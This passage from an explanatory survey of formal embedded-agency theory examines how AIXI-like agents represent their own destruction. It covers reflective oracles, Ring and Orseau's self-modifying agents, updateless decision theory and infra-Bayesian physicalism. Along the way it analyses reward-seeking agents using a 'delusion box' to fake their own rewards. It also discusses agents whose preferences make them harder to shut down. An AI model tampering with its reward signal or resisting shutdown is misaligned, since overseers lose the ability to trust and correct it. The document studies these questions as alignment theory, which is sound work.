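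Reflective oracles also don't eliminate dogmatic priors. Leike and colleagues use them to build two reflective agents that play matching pennies, in which the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. Either could do better by changing its play, but each believes that any change would lead to zero reward forever. The earlier proof about AIXI therefore also applies to reflective AIXI, which would smash its hardware if given a suitably chosen prior. Nobody has proved anything comparable for a natural prior.

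Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling to avoid the problem of dogmatic priors. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its weight, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Agents that do this eventually play nearly best responses to one another, even in a game they didn't know at the start.

Thompson sampling would make the anvil problem worse. In the original toy case, hypothesis B had a weight of 0.02 and predicted a high reward after smashing. AIXI weighs that reward against the risk of losing everything, but a Thompson sampler that picks B ignores the risk. If it avoids smashing under the other hypotheses, the weights never change, and it has a 2 per cent chance of smashing at each pick. After 35 picks, it is more likely than not to have destroyed itself. Catt and colleagues mention a related theorem that agents meeting some stronger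 standards of eventual optimality are certain to die.

Self-AIXI lacked a rich policy class that contains the agent's own policy. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to provide one, and the resulting agent can predict its own mistakes. However, the oracle completes policies as well as environments, so neither actions nor percepts can stop.

### Beliefs about the agent and its environment as one universe

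*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, combines these ideas. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes", each describing the agent's actions and percepts jointly. The paper uses reflective oracles, or a related oracle it introduces, to ensure that the agent's hypotheses include the universe containing the agent. The agent either plans with its predictions or, like Self-AIXI, learns a policy from them.

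Like joint AIXI, these agents drop premise 1, and their beliefs about themselves and their beliefs about the world can depend on each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always creates some dependence of this kind, because a universe is simpler to describe if its agents share code. They illustrate its effect with two identical agents playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent can cooperate because it takes its own choice as evidence of what the other agent will choose.

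The same kind of reasoning could help with anvils. Suppose the agent and its twin receive the same inputs and have always taken the same actions. In one possible universe both machines run the same code, and in another the agent's actions are independent coin tosses. After 20 choices between two actions, the evidence favours the shared code by a factor of about a million. If an anvil then crushes the twin and its actions stop, the shared code is a reason to expect that a similar blow would stop the agent's actions too. AIXI can't use this evidence. Nobody has proved that the embedded agent would draw this conclusion, and, as with Wyeth's electrodes, a universe in which the agent's own machine is an exception would fit the evidence equally well.

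The agent can also represent the end it has inferred. The construction with the new oracle includes all lower semicomputable semimeasures, so a universe may stop after either a percept or an action, and premise 2 fails. If the agent takes its later actions from its predictions, a missing action counts as zero reward, and the half of premise 3 that fails for Self-AIXI also fails here. In the example with "broken" and "intact", the agent would value smashing at 0.253 and keep working. If it maximised over its later actions instead, it would discard the missing action, as joint AIXI does. Premise 4 still holds in both cases, because the format of the history fixes which symbols are the agent's actions and percepts.

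Meulemans and colleagues address a different problem. In an appendix on what a theory of embedded intelligence should achieve, they object that joint AIXI isn't lower semicomputable, so when it interacts with a computable environment, the two together may form a universe outside its hypothesis class. Their agents avoid this, at least in arbitrarily close approximations. But they expressly leave aside both agents that modify their own policies and environments that modify the agent's policy. An anvil dropped on the agent's computer belongs to the second group, so an agent could meet all their requirements and still destroy itself.

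## Does it help if the hypotheses describe a world that contains the agent?

An agent can predict its own actions without knowing that a particular machine produces them. Several proposals place that machine in the world the agent's hypotheses describe, which means giving up premises 1 and 4. A hypothesis then describes a world instead of a stream of percepts, and no fixed rule equates a program's output with what the agent sees. The earliest work of this kind keeps both premises but lets the environment overwrite the agent's code.

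### Code that the environment can overwrite

In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published two papers about agents like AIXI whose code is part of the environment. In the first, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, the environment can read the code, but only the agent can change it. Such an agent is already mortal in one sense, because it can turn itself into a program that no longer pursues its goal. Ring and Orseau compare agents of this kind using a thought experiment (see the entry *Simpleton Gambit*). The agent is offered more reward than it could get any other way if it turns itself into a simpleton, a program that takes the same default action forever, and a utility maximizer accepts the offer.

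In the second paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), the environment can also write the code. A device outside the environment, with unlimited speed, runs whatever code it finds there. At each step, the code outputs an action and a proposal for its own successor. The environment may adopt the proposal, alter it or delete it, and the next percept includes the code $c$ that the device will actually run. The value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ becomes

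$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o,\,c}\rho(o,c\mid ha)\,\bigl[w\,u(h')+v(h',\,c(h'))\bigr],$$

where $\rho$ stands for the agent's beliefs, $h'$ is the history after the new percept, $u$ is the utility of that history (for a reward-seeking agent, the latest reward) and $w$ is its discount weight. AIXI's formula has a maximum over the next action where this one has $c(h')$, the action that the code $c$ outputs. The agent maximizes only at the present step, and its later actions come from whatever code the environment has left in place.

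In this framework, "I am smashed" is the hypothesis that the next percept contains the simpleton's code, or no code at all. Percepts would still arrive after that, but nothing intelligent would respond to them.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step by working. It believes that dropping an anvil on its code will, with probability $x$, bring a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Otherwise, the damaged code will do no work and earn nothing. Smashing the code is then worth $x$ per step, so the agent refuses unless $x$ is at least 0.5. An agent with AIXI's formula could make the same predictions about its code and would still plan to go back to work if the reward of 1 didn't appear. It would value smashing the code at $x + 0.5(1-x)$ per step, which is more than 0.5 for any $x$ above zero.

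The changed formula corrects the agent's expectations about its later actions but does not protect it from false promises of reward. An agent that wrongly believes it faces the Simpleton Gambit will accept and, as the entry points out, end up with very little. The agent must also learn that anvils delete code, and the relative odds it gives to "the anvil deletes my code" and "the anvil leaves it intact" depend on program length, as they do for AIXI.

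### Why a reward-seeker may act like a survivor

Ring and Orseau also give the agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its own percepts before they arrive. A reward-seeking agent uses the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. They calculate that an agent expecting an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box will start doing this, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box's existence. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

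They compare this agent with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its original code is in place and 0 otherwise. Their claim is that the two behave identically if three conditions hold:

1. The agent knows its true environment.
2. The only programs that can ever run are the agent's original code and a simpleton that makes the box output a reward of 0.
3. Faking the reward doesn't cost the agent any information, because the rest of the percept still shows what is really happening.

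The original code sets the reward to 1 while it runs, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton runs. So the reward is 1 exactly when the original code is in place, which is the survival agent's utility function. Ring and Orseau argue for this statement but don't present it as a theorem. They think it reasonable to expect that a learning agent would come to behave the same way.

An agent of this kind would avoid anvils. But this result depends on the second condition, particularly on what the box does after the code is gone. If the box kept running the last program it received, the reward would stay at 1 after the agent was destroyed, and the agent would have no reason to prevent its own destruction. As with the dead sensor register, the outcome depends on how the engineers built the device.

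The results are less clear-cut for agents with other goals. An agent that seeks correct predictions can use the box to feed itself percepts that are easy to predict, and it too has to stay alive to continue. But using the box blinds it, so it may miss an approaching danger. A knowledge-seeking agent, which wants percepts it could not have predicted, has no use for the box. Ring and Orseau argue that it would still protect its code, since it can't learn much after turning into a simpleton, but that survival alone would not satisfy it.

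Even the survival agent can form lasting false beliefs about danger. In one example, whenever the agent takes action 0, the environment deletes its program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this is likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it won't find out if the environment later stops deleting programs.

In Ring and Orseau's framework, the device that runs the agent's code still lies outside the environment, so an anvil can erase the program but can't crush the processor. Putting the code into the environment also limits what any agent can achieve. For every reward-seeking agent, there is an environment that checks for its code, gives it a reward of 0 for ever, and gives every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

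### The agent as bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the external device. They warn that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its memory or computing device, which is close to the anvil argument. To remedy this, they first move the agent's memory as well as its code into the environment, then let the environment carry out the agent's computations. One can picture the world as a Turing machine with several tapes. One tape holds the agent, and the machine reads and writes it like any other.

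If $\pi_t$ stands for the contents of the agent's tape at step $t$, the value of a history of such contents is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

This formula contains no actions, no percepts and no maximum. The world's own dynamics, as described by $\rho$, produce everything that happens to the tape. Maximization happens once, before the first step, when a designer chooses the initial contents $\pi_1$ with the highest value, out of all those up to a certain length. (Without a limit on the length, the best initial program might be infinitely long.)

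Here "I am smashed" is an ordinary statement about the tape. It means that after some step, the cells that held the program contain the equivalent of dust and broken circuits, and they compute nothing useful. Premises 1 and 3 no longer apply, because the formula doesn't separate percepts from actions or the agent's computation from the world's. Premise 4 partly remains, because the designer has to specify which part of the world the utility function reads. Orseau and Ring note that this part could be the entire environment.

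They illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent is a square patch of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". The utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders come in from outside and can destroy the heart. Suppose one design does nothing and has a 10 per cent chance of losing its heart at each step, while another can deflect most gliders and has a 1 per cent chance. The heart survives for 9 steps on average in the first design and 99 in the second, so the designer should choose the second.

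The chosen design might deflect gliders by reflex, without any beliefs about them, and Orseau and Ring point out that the utility function need not appear anywhere in the agent's code. The formula therefore no longer depends on whether the agent can express its own destruction. Instead, $\rho$ contains the designer's estimate of the danger. If falling anvils are harmless according to $\rho$, the best design under $\rho$ may have no protection against them.

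Orseau and Ring acknowledge this, writing that genuine choice belongs only to the processes that set up the initial program, such as the programmers, and that people "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence. One can derive a good deal about learning and planning from AIXI's definition alone, but a formula that amounts to "choose the bits that lead to the best outcome" gives no such results until somebody supplies a model of the world.

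Orseau and Ring also set aside the question of how the program should reason about itself. Their formula compares whole programs by their results, so the best one will handle self-reference as well as its circumstances require. Someone who has to write the program still needs to answer the question. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model to study agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can find a suitable proof. An agent of this kind that reasons about its successors with too much logical power becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while one that reasons with too little can't approve obviously good ones.

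### Simple worlds and revisable bridge rules

A theory of learning should provide the designer's $\rho$. *Naturalised induction* is the problem of finding such a theory for an agent that is itself a physical object. Bensinger contrasts naturalised inductors with Cartesian ones such as Solomonoff induction. The entry *Naturalized Induction* treats the problem as a question of which hypotheses an AI should be able to consider and how much initial weight it should give them.

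Each hypothesis pairs a world that has simple laws with a bridge rule, which the agent can revise in light of evidence. In a discussion under one of Bensinger's posts, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could treat any event in its computer's memory as an observation. Such an agent could learn, for instance, that it has a new camera without anyone changing its definition.

"I am smashed" then takes two statements. A world description says that the anvil crushes a certain computer, and a bridge rule says that the agent's percepts are the contents of that computer's sensor register. Together they imply that no percept follows. Suppose the agent runs on computer 7 in a room full of similar machines:

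| World | Bridge rule | After an anvil hits computer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy blows break computers | My percepts are in the register of computer 7 | No more percepts |
| Heavy blows break computers | My percepts are in that register until it breaks, and then consist of the view from the ceiling | A view of the room |
| Heavy blows break every computer except number 7 | My percepts are in the register of computer 7 | Work continues |

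The agent can now learn from what happens to other machines. If one theory implies that a heavy blow always breaks a computer, and a rival implies that it does so only half the time, watching ten computers break under heavy blows reduces the rival's odds by a factor of 1,024. The agent then assigns a higher probability to a heavy blow breaking its own computer.

However, watching other machines doesn't help the agent choose between the three hypotheses in the table, which agree about every computer except number 7 and differ otherwise only in length. If each exception adds ten bits, the two false hypotheses together have odds of about 1 to 500 against the true one. AIXI's mixture contains programs corresponding to all three, but it also contains the bare viewpoint program, which may be shorter than any of them. A naturalised prior would have to penalise that program heavily or exclude it,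 for example by allowing only bridge rules that point to events inside a machine. Without such a restriction, an agent with a revisable bridge rule can find the true hypothesis but has little reason to prefer it.

### Why this is a problem and not yet an algorithm

Nate Soares tried to state the problem precisely in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, begins with what Solomonoff's theory looks like as a problem. For each program $M$ that might produce the data, a predictor $A$ gets a score $S_M(A)$ for how much probability it gave to the symbols that $M$ printed. Its total score is

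$$\sum_M 2^{-\ell(M)}\,S_M(A),$$

and the problem is to find the predictor with the highest total. Writing this down takes three choices: a set of possible environments, a way of scoring the predictor in each, and a weighting of the environments. Once somebody has made them, the ideal solution follows almost immediately. Soares finds that for a predictor inside its environment, all three choices are open.

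- The set of environments should include only worlds that contain the algorithm, since most programs don't. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. The set must also include the real world, whose physics may turn out to be unlike anything scientists now expect.
- It is unclear how to score a predictor that can alter what it is trying to predict. It could build new sensors or make its surroundings more monotonous, and the environment could change its internal workings halfway through.
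- The weighting should favour simple worlds, but defining simplicity for a set of "possible realities" may be difficult.

Soares therefore doesn't define an agent whose treatment of anvils we could calculate, or even a complete formula for such an agent to maximize. Solomonoff's solution doesn't carry over because it requires a reasoner larger than every environment it considers, and an embedded agent has to reason about a world that it can't compute. Soares says that this kind of reasoning requires a theory of logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about the results of calculations that one hasn't carried out, and that no satisfactory theory existed. In a footnote, he adds that Orseau and Ring's formula does little to clarify the problem because it requires a $\rho$ that already expresses our beliefs about the world.

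Acting raises further difficulties, which Soares illustrates with the "Heating Up game". Each agent can take one prize from a box with action P. Action X would crack the box open and yield all ten prizes, but finding X takes an enormous calculation, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. If two agents both output X, one after an efficient calculation and the other after a wasteful one that overheats its computer, the first gets ten prizes and the second gets none. AIXI's framework can't represent this difference, because its environments respond only to the agent's actions and not to the work of computing them. The anvil is a cruder case of the same problem, in which the outcome depends on the state of the computer.

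The agent may also need a goal that concerns the world instead of its rewards, as in the toy case without premise 1. Soares gives the example of an agent that wants as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To pursue this goal, the agent must be able to find the carbon atoms in any hypothesis it considers. A world described in terms of quantum fields has no list of atoms, and it may contain borderline cases that the definition of diamond doesn't address. Soares calls this the problem of ontology identification and leaves it open.

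### The updateless reply

Some readers of Bensinger's posts thought that a solution already existed. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, regards a decision as a fact about what an algorithm outputs. Facts about algorithms have physical consequences. From Fermat's Last Theorem, one can predict that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. In the same way, what the agent's algorithm outputs has consequences wherever a physical system runs that algorithm. The agent chooses a complete plan $f$, which assigns an action to every possible input. Written informally, the plan is

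$$f^*=\arg\max_f\sum_W w_W\,U\bigl(W\text{ if my algorithm computes }f\bigr),$$

where $W$ ranges over possible worlds, $w_W$ is the weight of a world and $U$ measures how good it is. The agent never asks which part of a world its percepts are, so its defenders argued that it needs no special bridge rules for experiences.

One commenter applied this to the anvil. The agent searches each world for whatever depends on its algorithm's output, and finds several things, including its own computer. If it considers the output that drops the anvil, it sees that much less will depend on its output afterwards. So "I am smashed" describes a world where, after some moment, nothing depends on what the algorithm would output. An agent with ordinary goals gives that world a low utility because the agent can no longer improve it.

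This reasoning addresses premise 3 because the agent doesn't imagine itself acting through a broken machine. Whether it refuses to smash itself still depends on its goals and beliefs. If a replacement would do the job equally well, the agent has no reason to avoid losing its influence. If it gives too much weight to worlds in which crushing its computer leads to something wonderful, it will drop the anvil.

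Yudkowsky agreed that the theory might explain one aspect of bridge rules but would not call it a full solution, and listed what it leaves unsolved:

- It doesn't say which possible worlds to consider or how to weight them.
- It doesn't say how to recognise, in a world made of particles, the processes that run the agent's algorithm.
- It relies on a component that works out what would follow if the algorithm had a given output, and nobody knows how to build that component.
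- A real agent's model of the world is much smaller than the world, so the agent has to reason about tables and computers without simulating their atoms.
- It doesn't explain how an agent made of parts should modify itself.
- The plan takes inputs in a fixed format, so it is unclear what happens when the agent gains a new sensor.

The last item is what remains of premise 4. A defender answered that a preprocessor could convert any sensory data into a standard digital format, and saw no need to handle agents without such a boundary. Yudkowsky replied that adding a sensor might then amount to building a successor with different inputs, which raises the unsolved problem of how an agent can trust its successors.

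They also disagreed about what counts as a solution. The defender accepted that the weighting of worlds was an open problem but expected several of the other problems to disappear given a good theory of logical uncertainty. Any AI project needs such a theory anyway, the defender argued, so reducing the anvil problem to it would count as solving it. Yudkowsky found this as doubtful as expecting a theory of probability to reveal the one correct prior. Bensinger added that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or teaches something new. Yudkowsky's objection matters more for the anvil argument, because the argument's claim about probability concerns the weights that the updateless formula leaves unspecified.

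### Asking which programs the world is running

In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel tried to fill some of these gaps with mathematics in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They object to bridge rules partly because they let an agent believe absurd exceptions to physical laws. If someone throws a towel over AIXI's camera, for example, AIXI has to take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. This exception adds only a few bits to a program because an all-black image is simple to describe in pixels. In physical terms, a covered camera is a complicated arrangement of matter, and no sensible law would mention it. The exception on which the anvil argument relies, in which percepts continue after the register breaks, can also take few bits to specify for the same reason.

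Their hypotheses describe the world without a built-in point of view. Each one is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of all programs. This belief is a credal set, or more exactly a set of measures whose totals may be less than one. The agent judges a policy by the worst case in the set.

A construction called the *bridge transform* takes such a hypothesis and derives which programs the universe is running. It tests whether the physical world would look different if a program had a different output. For example, suppose a robot's code receives an image of a red room and outputs "left" or "right". If it outputs "left", the robot's arm ends up on the left with probability 0.9. If it outputs "right", the arm still ends up on the left with probability 0.2. The two distributions for the arm's position overlap by $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$, so the probability that the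 universe is *not* running the code on that image is at most 0.3. If they didn't overlap, the universe would certainly be running it.

The agent finds itself by applying this test to its own source code. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explains that a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if it implies that the universe runs the agent's code with a red room as input. One mathematical rule replaces the bridge rule that each hypothesis would otherwise have, so a hypothesis can't gain from a convenient exception in its own rule.

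In this theory, "I am smashed" means that the universe runs the agent's code on every part of the agent's history up to the anvil, and that afterwards the physical world looks the same whatever the code would output on any longer history. The overlap in the arm example becomes complete here. A hypothesis about the agent's end can still include the laboratory, the staff and the broken computer, as Bensinger wanted.

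Kosoy and Appel show how to value such an end for a "selfish" agent, one that cares only about its own history. They assume a final time step and measure outcomes by loss, so lower is better. If $H$ is the set of histories that the agent actually experiences, and $L(d)$ is the loss of a complete history $d$, the loss of the outcome is

$$\min_{h\in H}\ \max_{d\text{ continues }h} L(d).$$

A history that stops early counts as if it had continued in the worst possible way. Suppose there are ten steps, the loss at each step is one minus the reward, and working gives a reward of 0.5. Working for all ten steps gives a loss of 5. If the agent smashes its computer after four steps of work, the loss is 2 for those steps and 6 for the missing ones, a total of 8. Wyeth and Hutter's pessimistic reading of missing probability also gives a history that ends the value of its worst continuation.

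The theory also makes it harder to construct the hypotheses that make smashing look worthwhile. In the original toy case, hypothesis A predicted that the agent would continue its job after the anvil. A physicalist version would have to describe a second machine that runs the agent's code on the later percepts. If A's weight moved to hypotheses with no such machine, smashing would again be worth only 0.02, even if B, which predicts a high reward, kept all its weight. B would need a machine of its own, so it would probably lose weight too. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss anvils, so this application to the toy case is an inference from the definitions.

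If a second machine is running the same agent, the agent may not object to the destruction of the first. The theory does not define how many copies of an agent are running. Kosoy argues that it is unclear whether two servers side by side, or one computer that calculates every byte twice, contain one copy or two. If copies have different histories, the minimum in the formula selects the copy that is best off, so a selfish agent would accept an anvil falling on its own computer if a better-off copy was safe elsewhere.

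A corrupted action seems to be a more serious problem for this agent than for AIXI. Kosoy says that the agent takes no responsibility for a simulation of itself that remembers doing something the agent wouldn't have done. This protects the agent from being misled by false memories, but an electrode that changes an action before the machine records it produces the same kind of memory. The agent's experienced history would then seem to stop at the intervention, and the electrode would have much the same effect in the formula as an anvil.

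### What physicalism costs

The main drawback is a restriction on what the agent can want. The bridge transform can show that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations. An agent that prepares for the worst case must therefore assume that any program it would like to stop is running anyway. Kosoy and Appel conclude that running more programs can never increase the agent's loss, which they call the *monotonicity principle*.

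For a selfish agent, the principle makes death the worst outcome. This rules out the suicidal agent that Martin and colleagues proposed as a safeguard, and Kosoy and Appel note that it makes a selfish agent harder to shut down. The principle also forbids some ordinary human preferences. For example, the agent can't want there to be fewer programs that amount to a person suffering, and it can't regard any world as worse than an empty one.

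One of the possible ways out that they list concerns how probable the agent thinks its own death is. The agent has never died before, so if its prior is open-minded, it will always give some probability to an "afterlife" in which its code continues to run. That makes death look better than the worst possible outcome. A preference for dying over a terrible life could then be a bias in the prior towards not believing in death. On this view, a physicalist agent can represent its own death and still give it too little probability. About a year after the original post, a review comment under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, though its author still considered the theory the best guess about naturalised induction.

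Kosoy and Appel also don't have a physicalist counterpart of AIXI, because their agent must find its own source code in the world and an uncomputable agent has none. They expect that one could prove that computable agents can get arbitrarily high scores on their measure of intelligence. These agents would read their own code and search through policies by brute force. The published mathematics covers only finite sets of programs and outcomes.

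They also had not proved that such an agent learns well. In the interview, Kosoy sketches a simple guarantee that should be provable. If the agent can tell two kinds of universe apart by an experiment that does almost no harm, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start which kind it was in. The guarantee would cover harmless tampering with the agent's computer. It would not cover the difference between a universe where the anvil ends the agent's existence and one where it doesn't, unless some less harmful experiment also distinguishes them.
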